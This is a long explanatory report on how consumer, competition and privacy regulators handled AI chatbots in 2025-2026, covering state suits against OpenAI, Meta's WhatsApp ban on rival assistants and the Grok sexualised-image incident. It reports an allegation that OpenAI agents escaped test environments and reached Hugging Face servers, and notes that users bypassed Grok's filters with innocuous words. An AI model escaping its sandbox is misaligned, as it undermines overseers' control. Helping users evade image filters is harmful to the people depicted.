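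Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October. Individuals at other AI companies had received similar demands, but the FTC did not name them. Anthropic had warned investors that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi thought the FTC's focus on the company appeared to confirm this. The demands to people at other companies are some evidence that the FTC did not single out Anthropic, though outsiders can't judge this without knowing who received them. Anthropic also told investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design.

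By early December the FTC had not announced a complaint, a settlement or any finding against either company. Even a successful case might cost them little at first. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first breach of section 5, though a separate privacy law lets it seek fines immediately over children's data. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court also took away the agency's main way of getting refunds through the courts. The FTC's strongest tool is an order, because a company that breaks one can owe more than $50,000 for each violation.

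### State attorneys general

Each US state has its own consumer protection law, usually modelled on the FTC Act and enforced by the state's attorney general. Many of these laws allow fines for a first violation, so a state can threaten a company with larger immediate fines than the FTC can.

States also started with claims about accuracy. In September 2024 Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises hospital patients' records. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" (the rate of serious invented statements) of less than one in 100,000, which the state alleged was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid nothing, but agreed to explain how it calculates such figures.

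The law firm Troutman's *Privacy, Security and AI Enforcement Report* (2026) counts nine state actions on AI in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 12 in the first four months of 2026. These figures overstate enforcement because they include guidance and statements of priorities. Seven of the 12 entries for 2026 are of that kind and an eighth is a letter to Congress from 42 attorneys general, which leaves four. The apparent increase therefore reflects states' intentions more than cases against companies. Of the 36 AI entries since 2020, Troutman labels only six as concerning chatbots or similar assistants.

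Kentucky sued Character Technologies, which runs the companion service Character.AI, in January 2026, alleging that it endangered children and violated consumer and privacy law. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June. On 14 October eight more states sued OpenAI, each in its own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Arab News' *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) reports Iowa's allegations that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to kill themselves or hurt others. OpenAI answered that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will continue to do so. California is investigating xAI over sexual images made with Grok.

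The Arkansas complaint against OpenAI shows how a state can use harmful answers to bring a deception case. The state alleges that OpenAI sold ChatGPT as safe and suitable for teenagers while knowing that it had encouraged self-harm, fed delusions and helped people plan violence (Stan, 2026, *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*). On this theory, Arkansas has to prove that OpenAI described the product as safe, that the description was misleading and that it mattered to users, but not that ChatGPT caused a particular death. OpenAI has some room to argue over the word "safe", because no general-purpose model is free of risk and users may not expect one to be. The outcome of that argument could depend on internal records of what the company knew.

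Arkansas also alleges that OpenAI violated a state law on children's online privacy by collecting children's data without proper age checks and keeping it too long. The state seeks refunds, damages and $10,000 for each violation, plus another $10,000 for each violation that harmed an older or disabled person. The total would depend on how the court counts violations. If it counted one for each of 50,000 users, the basic penalty would be $500 million, whereas a misleading advertisement counted as one violation would bring a penalty of $10,000.

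The state has also asked the court to stop OpenAI from testing its most advanced models until outside monitors confirm that its safeguards work, and to ban models that can improve themselves until OpenAI shows that they will act in line with human values. The complaint cites incidents in which OpenAI's agents escaped from test environments, including one in July when agents gained access to the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These requests go well beyond ordinary consumer law. A court can order a company to stop misleading people, but it may doubt that a deceptive-trade statute lets a county judge supervise AI research. Florida similarly asked a court in September to halt the development of ChatGPT while its case continues.

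OpenAI may also raise constitutional defences. In a private lawsuit over the death of a 14-year-old user, Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's words. In May 2025 a federal judge declined to accept that argument at an early stage and let most of the case proceed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court made no final ruling. States can partly avoid the problem by suing over advertisements, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial claims.

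No state appears to have won a judgment against a chatbot company over harm to minors by early December 2026.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Several states began investigating Character Technologies after the boy's family sued in 2024. They identified potential violations of consumer and privacy law, but the company went bankrupt while they were still pursuing them. Bankruptcy doesn't usually stop a state from enforcing its laws, but it makes a fine much harder to collect because other creditors also have claims.

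The states therefore turned to what would happen to the company's product and data. On 14 October, 40 attorneys general filed a notice in the bankruptcy court. Character Technologies had voluntarily restricted some features for minors, but a buyer could reverse the restrictions (Illinois Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). A settlement or court order before the bankruptcy might have made them harder to undo.

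In November, Oregon secured a court-appointed monitor to review the proposed sale of users' data (Nguyen, 2026, *Keeping Kids Safe*). Days later, the states challenged the sale itself. The company planned to auction its platform, Character.AI, on 1 December, along with the private chats from more than 21 million US accounts. Forty-two attorneys general opposed the plan (California Attorney General's Office, 2026, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns*). More than 2.1 million of the accounts were registered as belonging to minors, a figure that would not include children who lied about their age. Oregon objected mainly that nothing would require the buyer to protect the conversations (Duncan, 2026, *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*). No result of the auction was public by early December.

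### Italy's case on false answers

Italy's competition authority also enforces consumer law and is separate from the Garante, the data protection authority. In June 2025 it opened a case alleging that DeepSeek did not warn users clearly enough that its chatbot can invent facts. Under EU consumer law, a trader can mislead people by leaving out information that an average consumer needs to make a decision about a product.

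The case ended in a settlement announced in January 2026. DeepSeek promised to make its warnings more prominent and easier to understand, and the authority made the promises binding without finding a breach or imposing a fine. If DeepSeek breaks them, it risks a fine of up to €10 million. DeepSeek accepted these obligations within a year of rejecting the jurisdiction of another Italian authority, the Garante.

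The Italian authority avoided most of the difficulties in an American unfairness case. Because the alleged fault was a missing warning, it did not have to show that a user had relied on a false answer and been harmed. But a warning doesn't make the answers more accurate or tell users which ones are wrong, and people tend to stop noticing one that appears under every reply. Data protection authorities are stricter about warnings when the false answer concerns a real person.

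### British guidance on AI agents

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has concentrated on businesses that let AI deal with their customers. In March 2026 it published guidance for businesses on using AI agents for tasks such as handling refunds or changing subscriptions. A business is responsible for what its agent says and does, much as it is for an employee, even if another company supplied the agent. The CMA advises businesses to be open about using agents, set them up to comply with consumer law, check their performance and fix problems quickly.

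If a shop's AI agent wrongly refuses a refund, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority can act against the shop without working out why the model made the mistake. This helps customers of businesses that deploy a model, but it helps much less when a general-purpose chatbot gives bad advice about someone else's product, or when a user can't bring herself to leave a companion chatbot.

The CMA's powers are stronger than the FTC's. Since April 2025, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has allowed it to decide, without going to court, that a business has broken consumer law. It can fine the business up to £300,000 or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for a first breach. It does not appear to have used these powers against a chatbot provider.

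European consumer law might also deal with dependence more easily than the American unfairness test. Instead of proving injury, an authority can show that a practice is likely to distort an average consumer's "transactional decision". The European Commission's 2021 guidance on the law treats the choice to keep using an online service, for instance by scrolling further through a feed, as such a decision. An authority could argue that a character that begs a user to stay distorts the same kind of choice, but it would still have to show that the pleading goes beyond ordinary persuasion. The argument remains largely untested for chatbots.

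### The reach and limits of a general law

Consumer law can apply to a chatbot across different subjects, which is a considerable advantage when harms span several fields. Arkansas covered medical advice, suicide, delusions, violence and children's data in a single complaint, and it didn't have to show that ChatGPT was a medical device or a search engine.

The law is much weaker at preventing those harms. Nobody has to show a consumer regulator that a chatbot is safe before releasing it, and most cases begin after complaints, news reports or deaths. An investigation can last longer than the model that caused the problem stays in use. Guidance and binding commitments can come earlier, as in Britain and Italy, but so far they have mainly produced advice and better warnings.

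Deception cases also depend heavily on what a company said, so companies benefit more from cautious advertising than from cautious design. The claims test for medical devices has much the same effect. Saying nothing isn't a complete defence, because the FTC can treat failing to disclose a known danger as deceptive. A company's own safety tests then become the best evidence against it, which could discourage some companies from testing thoroughly or writing down the results. Regulators can reduce this risk by treating an untested safety claim as a breach in itself, as the FTC did with DoNotPay's claims about its robot lawyer.

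Some states have responded by imposing specific duties on companies that offer companion chatbots. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a human. California added similar duties in January 2026, with extra protections for minors. A prosecutor can prove that a reminder or procedure is missing without proving that anyone was harmed. However, neither law prohibits a chatbot character from pleading with an adult to continue a conversation.

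## Competition: mergers, market power and access for rival chatbots

Competition law governs how companies treat one another, while consumer law governs how they treat their customers. It rests on the theory that people get better and cheaper products when firms have to compete for them. Authorities that examine the chatbot business mostly ask whether a deal has given one company control or influence over another, and whether a company with market power is using it to shut out rivals. Competition law covers chatbot companies like any other business, but merger law applies only to deals that meet its thresholds, and most of the AI partnerships that the UK authority examined did not meet them.

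### When a partnership counts as a merger

Training a large model is so expensive that OpenAI and Anthropic raised much of their money from the companies that sell them computing power. Microsoft, Amazon and Google took minority stakes or similar financial interests in the developers, signed long cloud computing contracts with them and obtained licences to use their models, but did not buy either developer outright.

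Britain's CMA can review such a deal only if it creates a "relevant merger situation". The CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision* on Amazon and Anthropic explains that this requires two businesses to "cease to be distinct" and the deal to pass one of two size tests. When the CMA reviewed the 2024 deals, a deal passed if the target's UK turnover exceeded £70 million a year, or if the two businesses together supplied at least a quarter of some product in the UK and the deal increased that share. The CMA must also act within four months of a completed deal, normally counted from when the deal becomes public.

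Under UK law, two businesses can cease to be distinct without either buying the other. According to Macfarlanes' *Open and shut lessons from the CMA's Microsoft OpenAI merger inquiry*, the law recognises three levels of control, from lowest to highest: material influence over a company's policy, control in practice (de facto control) and legal control. A move from one level to the next counts as a new merger.

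| Deal | Decision | Result | Deciding reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection | September 2024 | A merger, which the CMA cleared | Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much |
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | Outside merger law | The deal passed neither size test |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | Outside merger law | Google had not gained material influence |
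| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | Outside merger law | Microsoft's influence had not grown into de facto control |

Inflection was the start-up behind a chatbot called Pi. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of its staff, including its co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, and paid for a licence to its technology. The CMA decided that a team and its know-how can amount to a business even if the company they leave still exists. A company therefore can't count on avoiding merger review in Britain by hiring a rival's staff instead of buying its shares. The CMA cleared the deal because Pi had few UK users and Inflection seemed unlikely to become a strong competitor.

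Amazon invested $4 billion in Anthropic. It obtained the right to advise Anthropic on significant business issues and to hear early about a possible change of control, so that it could make a counteroffer. The CMA never decided whether this gave Amazon material influence. In a statement quoted in the Jersey Evening Post's *Competition regulator clears Amazon’s partnership with AI firm Anthropic*, the CMA said it did not need to, because the deal met neither size test. The tests were poorly suited to young AI companies, which can be worth billions while earning little in the UK, because neither test depends on how much the investor paid.

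Google had also invested in Anthropic and supplied it with computing power. The CMA first called for comments on the partnership on 30 July 2024 and made its decision on 19 November (*Alphabet Inc. (Google LLC) / Anthropic merger inquiry*, 2024). Here the CMA did consider influence, and found that the partnership had not given Google enough of it.

Parliament has since changed the thresholds. Since January 2025, the CMA has also been able to review a deal if one party has at least a third of the UK supply of a product and UK turnover above £350 million, and the other party has a link to the UK. Amazon's cloud business might well meet the supply and turnover conditions. A similar investment made today would be easier to review, although it would still have to give Amazon material influence.

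### Fifteen months on Microsoft and OpenAI

The CMA's review of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI was the most important of these reviews and took the longest. The CMA invited comments on 8 December 2023, weeks after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and then reinstated him with Microsoft's support. It opened the formal inquiry on 4 March 2025 and announced its decision the next day.

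Macfarlanes reports the CMA's conclusion that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019. The time limit for reviewing that change had long passed, so the CMA had to establish whether Microsoft had later gained de facto control. Maginative's *UK Competition Watchdog Clears Microsoft-OpenAI Partnership* describes evidence that it had not. Microsoft had loosened its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing, and OpenAI had agreed a $500 billion data centre project with SoftBank. The CMA acknowledged that important parts of the partnership had changed during its investigation. The slow inquiry gave the companies time to make those changes, although OpenAI also had commercial reasons to want more suppliers.

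The CMA did not rule on whether the partnership harms competition. Joel Bamford, its executive director for mergers, warned that the decision was about jurisdiction and not a clean bill of health (ITPro's *The CMA just dropped its probe into the Microsoft–OpenAI deal*). Critics in TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* suspected that government pressure to promote growth had shaped the outcome. Their suspicion was understandable, because ministers had replaced the CMA's chair with a former head of Amazon UK that January. But the legal reasoning is enough to explain the result, and the critics had no direct evidence that politics changed it.

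### The American report on cloud partnerships

The FTC could look at the same partnerships without first deciding whether they were mergers. In January 2024 it ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to provide information under its power to study industries, which it later used for companion chatbots too. It published a staff report on 17 January 2025.

FTC staff found that the cloud companies had obtained rights to a share of the developers' revenue or profits, and to be consulted or exercise some control. The developers had to spend much of the investment on their partner's cloud services, so the cloud company gets part of its money back as sales and the developer becomes more dependent on one supplier's chips and software. Staff warned that the partnerships could make it harder for other developers to obtain computing power and skilled engineers, and more expensive for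 the partnered developers to switch suppliers. A cloud company could also learn sensitive details about a model that competes with its own.

The report describes risks and does not find that anyone broke the law. The FTC does not appear to have brought a case over any of the three partnerships since then. It opened a broader antitrust investigation of Microsoft in late 2024, covering cloud computing, software licences and AI, but had filed no public complaint by early December 2026.

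### Meta closes WhatsApp to other chatbots

Authorities have moved much faster when an established company closed a channel that rivals were already using. Meta's WhatsApp lets businesses connect their own systems to its messaging service, so an airline, for example, can answer customers there. For a time chatbot companies could connect too, and people could add ChatGPT as a contact and message it. OpenAI said more than 50 million people had done so, according to WABetaInfo's *Europe orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI assistants for free*.

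On 15 October 2025 Meta changed WhatsApp's terms for business users. From 15 January 2026 it would exclude companies whose main service on WhatsApp was a general-purpose assistant, leaving Meta AI as the only one. Businesses could still use AI for support functions such as answering customers' questions, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Meta faces probe over WhatsApp AI policy*. A bank could therefore still use OpenAI's model to help its customers on WhatsApp, but OpenAI could not offer its own chatbot there.

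Italy's competition authority had already begun investigating Meta in July 2025 for building Meta AI into WhatsApp without users asking for it. The theory was tying, which means using a dominant product to push a second product onto its customers. The new terms raised a second theory, refusal to deal. Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures* argues that the refusal was probably unlawful under a February 2025 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice.

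That judgment concerned Google's refusal to let an app for finding electric car chargers work with Android Auto, its system for car screens. Under older case law, a company seeking access to a dominant firm's facilities usually had to show that they were indispensable to its business. The Court held that this condition doesn't apply if the dominant firm built the platform for other companies to use. The firm can still justify a refusal, for instance by showing that access would endanger the platform's security or is technically impossible. Meta had opened its business service to outsiders, so it was in a weak position to argue that chatbot companies had to show the service was indispensable. It was also in a weak position to justify a refusal, because those companies had been using the service without any trouble visible outside Meta.

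### Interim measures

A full investigation of this kind can take years, and a favourable decision at the end won't help a start-up that lost its users early on. Competition authorities can respond with interim measures, which are temporary orders that apply while a case continues. To impose them under EU law, the European Commission must show that the company's conduct appears "at first sight" to break competition law and that there is an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition.

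The Italian Competition Authority (2025) widened its case on 25 November and on 24 December ordered Meta to suspend the new terms in Italy, three weeks before they were due to take full effect. Meta called the order "fundamentally flawed" and argued that chatbots had strained systems it had not designed for them (Reuters' *Italy watchdog orders Meta to halt WhatsApp terms barring rival AI chatbots* (2025)).

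The European Commission had opened its own investigation on 4 December, covering the rest of the European Economic Area. It told Meta on 9 February 2026 that it intended to impose interim measures. On 4 March Meta replaced the ban with a fee for rival assistants.

The dispute was then about price. In April the Commission reached the preliminary view that the fee had the same effect as the ban (European Commission, *Commission sends Meta fresh charge sheet on possible interim measures*). It also extended its investigation to Italy, taking over that part of the case. In May Meta offered a month of free access (Hancock, *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*).

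A per-message charge can easily exclude a chatbot because its conversations contain so many messages. At a hypothetical price of 5 cents per message, a user who received 20 replies a day would cost the provider about €30 a month. That is more than many chatbot subscriptions cost, and most users don't pay for one. An airline that sends a passenger two messages about a delayed flight would pay only 10 cents.

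On 9 June 2026 the European Commission gave Meta five working days to restore rival chatbots' access to WhatsApp on the terms that applied before 15 October 2025, which included free use. *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (European Commission, 2026) describes this as only the second such order under the current procedural law. The first was against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019. If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of annual turnover and add daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, explained in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026) that the order lasts until the investigation ends or, at the latest, until June 2029. She argued that Meta only had to go back to what it had been doing until January.

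Poke, a rival chatbot from a small American company, announced its return to WhatsApp within two days, and ChatGPT was back on 13 July, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT returns to WhatsApp in Europe*. ChatGPT's return came almost nine months after Meta announced the policy and six months after the ban began. OpenAI restored the service only in the European Economic Area, so users in Britain did not get it back.

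### Meta's appeal and the Brazilian case

Meta's objection to free access has some force. *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (ABC News, 2026) reports its complaint that OpenAI and other very large companies can now use for free a service that many European businesses pay for. Meta called this "regulatory overreach". Ribera replied that half of the complainants were American AI companies and that the rules protect competition regardless of nationality. That answers any suggestion of protectionism, but not the question of what Meta could fairly charge. *Poke available again on WhatsApp in Europe after EU action* (Ferrari and Crofts, 2026) reports that even Poke was willing to pay "reasonable" charges, and preferred a price per user to a price per message. If the Commission finds that Meta broke the law, it may have to settle the question of charges in its final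 decision.

Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August 2026, according to Slaughter and May, the law firm advising it. An appeal doesn't automatically suspend the order, but a judge can. In 2001 the president of the same court suspended interim measures that would have made the data company IMS Health license its competitors a system for organising pharmacy sales data. The Commission published its full decision against Meta on 20 October. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* lists three arguments that the Commission rejected: that rivals didn't need WhatsApp, that technical pressure justified excluding them, and that the fee had restored real access. The first is probably Meta's best argument on the facts, since anyone can use ChatGPT in a browser or its app, but it is weaker in law if the Android Auto judgment applies. By early December the Commission's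 main investigation was still open and the court had not made a final ruling.

Events in Brazil followed almost the same course. The competition authority, CADE, issued a preventive order on 12 January 2026. A federal court suspended the order later that month but afterwards reinstated it, having concluded that it was proportionate. CADE's tribunal confirmed the measure in March. Meta then charged for chatbots' messages and argued that the order prohibited only exclusion. In April the tribunal ruled that the charges broke the order and upheld a daily fine of 250,000 reais until Meta complied. Regulators in Europe and Brazil thus found that they had to control the price of access as well as the right to it, which requires much closer supervision than a ban on exclusion.

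### Google's AI answers

Google's market power raises a different problem, because its AI products depend on the companies they may harm. Google often answers a question with an AI Overview, a summary that a language model writes from web pages and that appears above the links. A reader who gets the answer there has less reason to visit the pages. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits with an AI summary and 15% of those without one. Questions that produce a summary may need fewer clicks anyway, so the difference may overstate the effect.

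On 9 December 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether Google is abusing a dominant position by using publishers' content, without fair payment or a real chance to refuse, for AI Overviews and AI Mode, a more conversational version of search. Publishers can refuse to let Google train its Gemini models on their pages, but it has been much harder for them to keep those pages out of AI Overviews without also losing the short extracts that attract readers in ordinary search results. The case also covers YouTube, where people who upload videos must let Google use them and where Google bars rival developers from training on them. The Commission does not appear to have reached a decision.

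Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can impose duties on Google without proving that the company has abused its market power. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 lets the CMA designate a company that has substantial and entrenched market power in a digital activity, and then write rules of conduct for it. The CMA designated Google on 10 October 2025 for general search, where Google handles more than 90% of UK queries.

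The CMA included AI Overviews and AI Mode in the designation but left out the Gemini assistant because it was not yet clear how people would use it. It promised to keep that choice under review. The CMA's rules can therefore cover a question typed into Google but not the same question typed into the Gemini app. The European Commission took a broader view of search when it designated ChatGPT a search engine under the Digital Services Act, but that law deals with risks to the public and does not require a finding of market power.

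In January 2026 the CMA proposed rules that would let publishers keep their content out of Google's AI Overviews while remaining in ordinary search. Its other proposals covered fair ranking, search engine choice screens and the transfer of users' data, according to Buza and Deeg (2026) in *Global Digital Policy Roundup*. The same month the Commission began to specify what Google must do under the EU's Digital Markets Act. One part concerns rival assistants' access to the Android features that Gemini uses, and the other concerns access to Google's search data, including whether chatbot providers qualify for it. In May the CMA opened an investigation into whether to designate Microsoft for its business software, which includes its Copilot assistant (Buza and Giardini, 2026, in *Global Digital Policy Roundup*).

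### Does more competition make chatbots safer?

None of these authorities had to consider whether a chatbot is safe. The Commission's order helps careless and careful providers alike return to WhatsApp. It may also weaken some protections. The Decoder notes that people can use ChatGPT on WhatsApp without an OpenAI account, which could make it harder for OpenAI to apply parental controls or other account-based settings. The authorities for data protection, consumer protection and online safety are responsible for dealing with that, and their powers over the chatbots don't change when Meta readmits them.

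Many competition officials expect rivalry to improve safety indirectly. Users can leave a chatbot that leaks conversations or invents court cases when there are other providers to switch to. Having more providers also limits how many organisations are affected when one model fails, which is a particular concern in finance. In July 2024 the CMA, the European Commission, the FTC and the US Department of Justice issued a joint statement on competition in AI. They promised to look closely at any claim that opening a product to rivals would harm privacy or security, because a dominant company can easily use such a claim as an excuse to keep rivals out.

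There is evidence from healthcare that competition can make a service safer. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) studied a reform that gave English patients more choice of hospital from 2006, and found that death rates fell more where hospitals faced more competition. The government fixed the prices, so hospitals could attract patients only through quality. Patients also had family doctors to advise them, whereas people choosing a chatbot have little comparable help.

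The opposing argument is that companies in a race will cut back on whatever slows them down. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) modelled this mathematically in *Racing to the precipice*. In their model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The risk of disaster can rise when there are more teams or when teams know more about one another's progress. This result depends on the winner gaining an enormous advantage, an assumption that fits the contest to build the most advanced AI models better than a contest for users on WhatsApp.

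Still, there is evidence of this pressure in practice. In April 2025 OpenAI announced that it might relax its own safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Its conditions included publicly acknowledging the change and first checking that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

Competition can also make a product worse when customers prefer an unsafe version. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined vehicle emissions tests in New York State, where drivers choose which private garage tests their car. Garages with more competitors nearby passed cars at a higher rate, apparently because drivers preferred lenient testers and the pollution harmed other people. A companion chatbot that flatters its users or ignores their age could win customers in the same way.

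The hospital and garage studies are compatible. Competition improves the qualities that customers can see and care about, but it may damage those they can't judge or don't want. It should therefore do more to improve privacy controls and reduce obvious factual errors than to prevent emotional dependence or stop chatbots from helping someone plan a crime. For harms like the last two, minimum standards that bind every provider would do more than another chatbot on WhatsApp. They would also protect careful companies from losing users to careless ones.

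Competition law could make it hard for providers to set such standards themselves. An agreement among OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to delay their next models might look like a cartel, even if they made it for safety reasons. Hua and Belfield (2021) concluded in *AI & Antitrust* that companies need to design safety cooperation carefully to stay within the law. Sharing test methods or reports of dangerous faults is much easier to defend than agreeing on release dates, because the companies can still compete on product, price and timing.

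## One incident before many regulators: the Grok images

In late 2025 and January 2026, users had Grok make sexualised images of real people, including children. Authorities in Europe, North America and Asia responded under different laws. Because they were responding to the same events, their actions are easier to compare than most regulators' records on chatbots, which involve different products and complaints.

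### How the images spread

xAI develops Grok, and since March 2025 it has belonged to the same group as the social network X. The fullest public account of the incident is the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). It describes three versions of Grok:

- Grok on X, a chatbot that X provides inside its own platform
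- @Grok, an account on X that xAI runs and that replies when a user mentions it in a thread
- standalone Grok, which is xAI's own website and app.

Anyone can see what @Grok posts in a public thread, but only the user can see what the other two versions produce, unless the user shares it.

From about April 2025, users could ask @Grok to edit photographs. In July xAI introduced a new image model, Grok Imagine, which was better at keeping a person's face recognisable. On 23 and 24 December, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including pictures other people had posted. The button took users to Grok's website, where they could alter the picture and download it or post it on X.

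Within days, people were using @Grok to undress women and children in ordinary photographs. X and xAI told the commissioner that "adversarial users" had got around the filters with innocuous words such as "floss". By 6 January, xAI faced a backlash from governments around the world, according to *Elon Musk's Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images* (Chan, 2026).

Nobody knows exactly how many images there were. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, including more than 23,000 of children. Press reports put the total at 1.8 million for roughly the same period. Such estimates depend on what counts as sexualised, and not every picture of someone in a swimsuit is illegal. The commissioner took no position on the total. By 6 March, X had removed only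 126 posts in response to reports from Canadian users, and xAI could not reliably count the images people made with standalone Grok.

### What X and xAI changed

The companies began investigating on 28 December. On 8 January xAI blocked @Grok from making sexualised images of identifiable people and restricted the account's image tools to paying X subscribers. It extended the block to the other two versions on 14 January. The same day X announced that it would stop users from generating images of real people in revealing clothing in places where such images are illegal, according to RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images* (2026).

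X told the Canadian commissioner that these measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half, but did not make the baseline clear. Nine Reuters journalists tested Grok after X announced the restrictions, and Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) reported that it still made such images even when they warned that the subjects did not consent. The public @Grok account was producing fewer of them, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. But Diciu's *Elon Musk's X still allows users to share sexual images* reported that X still let people post sexualised images from the standalone app. The Reuters test shows that the safeguards were easy to defeat, though it can't measure how often this happened in normal use.

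It is also hard to say which authority, if any, caused the changes. Ofcom wrote to X three days before the restrictions of 8 January, and Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok shortly before xAI extended them. X was under pressure from the press and its own users throughout.

### Nine responses

Ofcom (2026) contacted X on 5 January, gave it until 9 January to explain what it was doing to protect British users, and opened an investigation on 12 January. The ICO (2026) and Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) opened their own in February. Other authorities used quicker or less targeted powers.

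| Authority and start | Law and company | Question | Power used | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, UK, 12 January | Online Safety Act; X's Irish company | Did X assess and reduce the risk of illegal images, remove them quickly and keep children away from pornography? | Formal investigation with information orders | No finding; since October, limited to illegal content and complaints |
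| European Commission, 26 January | Digital Services Act; X | Did X assess and reduce the systemic risks of putting Grok on its platform? | Formal proceedings | Undecided |
| ICO, UK, 3 February | UK GDPR and Data Protection Act 2018; X's Irish company and xAI | Did they use personal data lawfully, fairly and openly, with safeguards in Grok's design? | Formal investigations | No public finding |
| Data Protection Commission, Ireland, 17 February | GDPR; X's Irish company | Did X have a legal basis, build in data protection and assess the impact in advance? | Statutory inquiry | No public finding |
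| Attorney general, California, 14 January | State laws on sexual deepfakes, child abuse images and unfair business practices; xAI | Did xAI help people create and spread illegal images? | Investigation, then a letter demanding that xAI stop | No public finding |
| Paris prosecutors, January | Criminal law; X and its managers | Were they complicit in spreading child abuse images and sexual deepfakes? | Criminal investigation, with a search of X's Paris office on 3 February | No public verdict |
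| Privacy Commissioner, Canada, 15 January | Federal privacy law for businesses; X Corp. and xAI | Did they have valid consent, and would a reasonable person find the purpose appropriate? | Investigation and non-binding recommendations | Both companies broke the law; problem unresolved |
| Communications ministry, Indonesia, 10 January | Rules for online service operators; X, for Grok | Did Grok have adequate protection against sexual deepfakes? | Temporary block | Access restored on conditions on 1 February |
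| Communications regulator, Malaysia, 11 January | Communications and Multimedia Act 1998; X and xAI | Had the companies done enough to prevent illegal images? | Temporary block | Access restored on 23 January |

Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok within two weeks of the first reports, whereas most of the formal cases have not reached a final decision. Indonesia lifted its block after 22 days and Malaysia after 12, once they had received assurances about safeguards. A block prevents all lawful use of the product, and people can often get around it, as many Italians tried to do when they lost access to ChatGPT in 2023.

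The French case, unlike the others, is criminal. Prosecutors had been investigating X since 2025 over other matters, and added the Grok images in January. They can search offices and pursue individuals, including Elon Musk, who controls both companies. In March Le Monde reported that prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value. To prove that, they would have to show intent, which Ofcom and the data protection authorities don't need to do.

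### Why Ofcom could not pursue standalone Grok

Ofcom is investigating X as a service where people see one another's posts, and X's duties on illegal content apply when someone posts an illegal image there. But standalone Grok could make the same image privately for one person, without a web search, and under the Online Safety Act those duties do not cover images made this way. On 3 February Ofcom said it therefore could not investigate the standalone service's creation of illegal images. It continued to question xAI and was considering a separate case about age checks for pornography.

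The "Edit Image" button shows how awkward this division is. A man who clicked it under a colleague's holiday photograph went to Grok's website, where Ofcom could not investigate how the new picture was made. If he then posted the picture on X, Ofcom could investigate how X dealt with it. If he emailed it to the colleague, none of the Act's duties on illegal content would apply to xAI.

X and Ofcom may also disagree about whether the Act's duties on illegal content cover @Grok's replies. Posts from an account that a social network controls are not user-generated content under the Act, so the replies could fall outside those duties if X controlled @Grok. However, xAI runs the account, and it told the Canadian commissioner that @Grok is in many ways "like any other user account on X". This helps Ofcom, although X could still argue that an account run by its sister company is effectively its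 own.

British criminal law also had a gap. Sharing an intimate image of an adult without consent was already an offence, but creating one, or asking someone to create it, became an offence only on 6 February, after most of the damage was done. Sexual images of children were illegal regardless of how they were made.

Data protection law applies to any company that decides why and how to use personal data, which includes photographs of recognisable people. The ICO therefore did not have to consider where an image appeared, and could investigate both X's Irish company and xAI, covering Grok's development as well as its use. It is examining their legal bases, their technical design choices and the safeguards they applied to the model. Macfarlanes' *X marks the spot* calls this "arguably the more straightforward regulatory path". The ICO's maximum fine is lower than Ofcom's, but the ICO can also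 order a company to change how it uses personal data.

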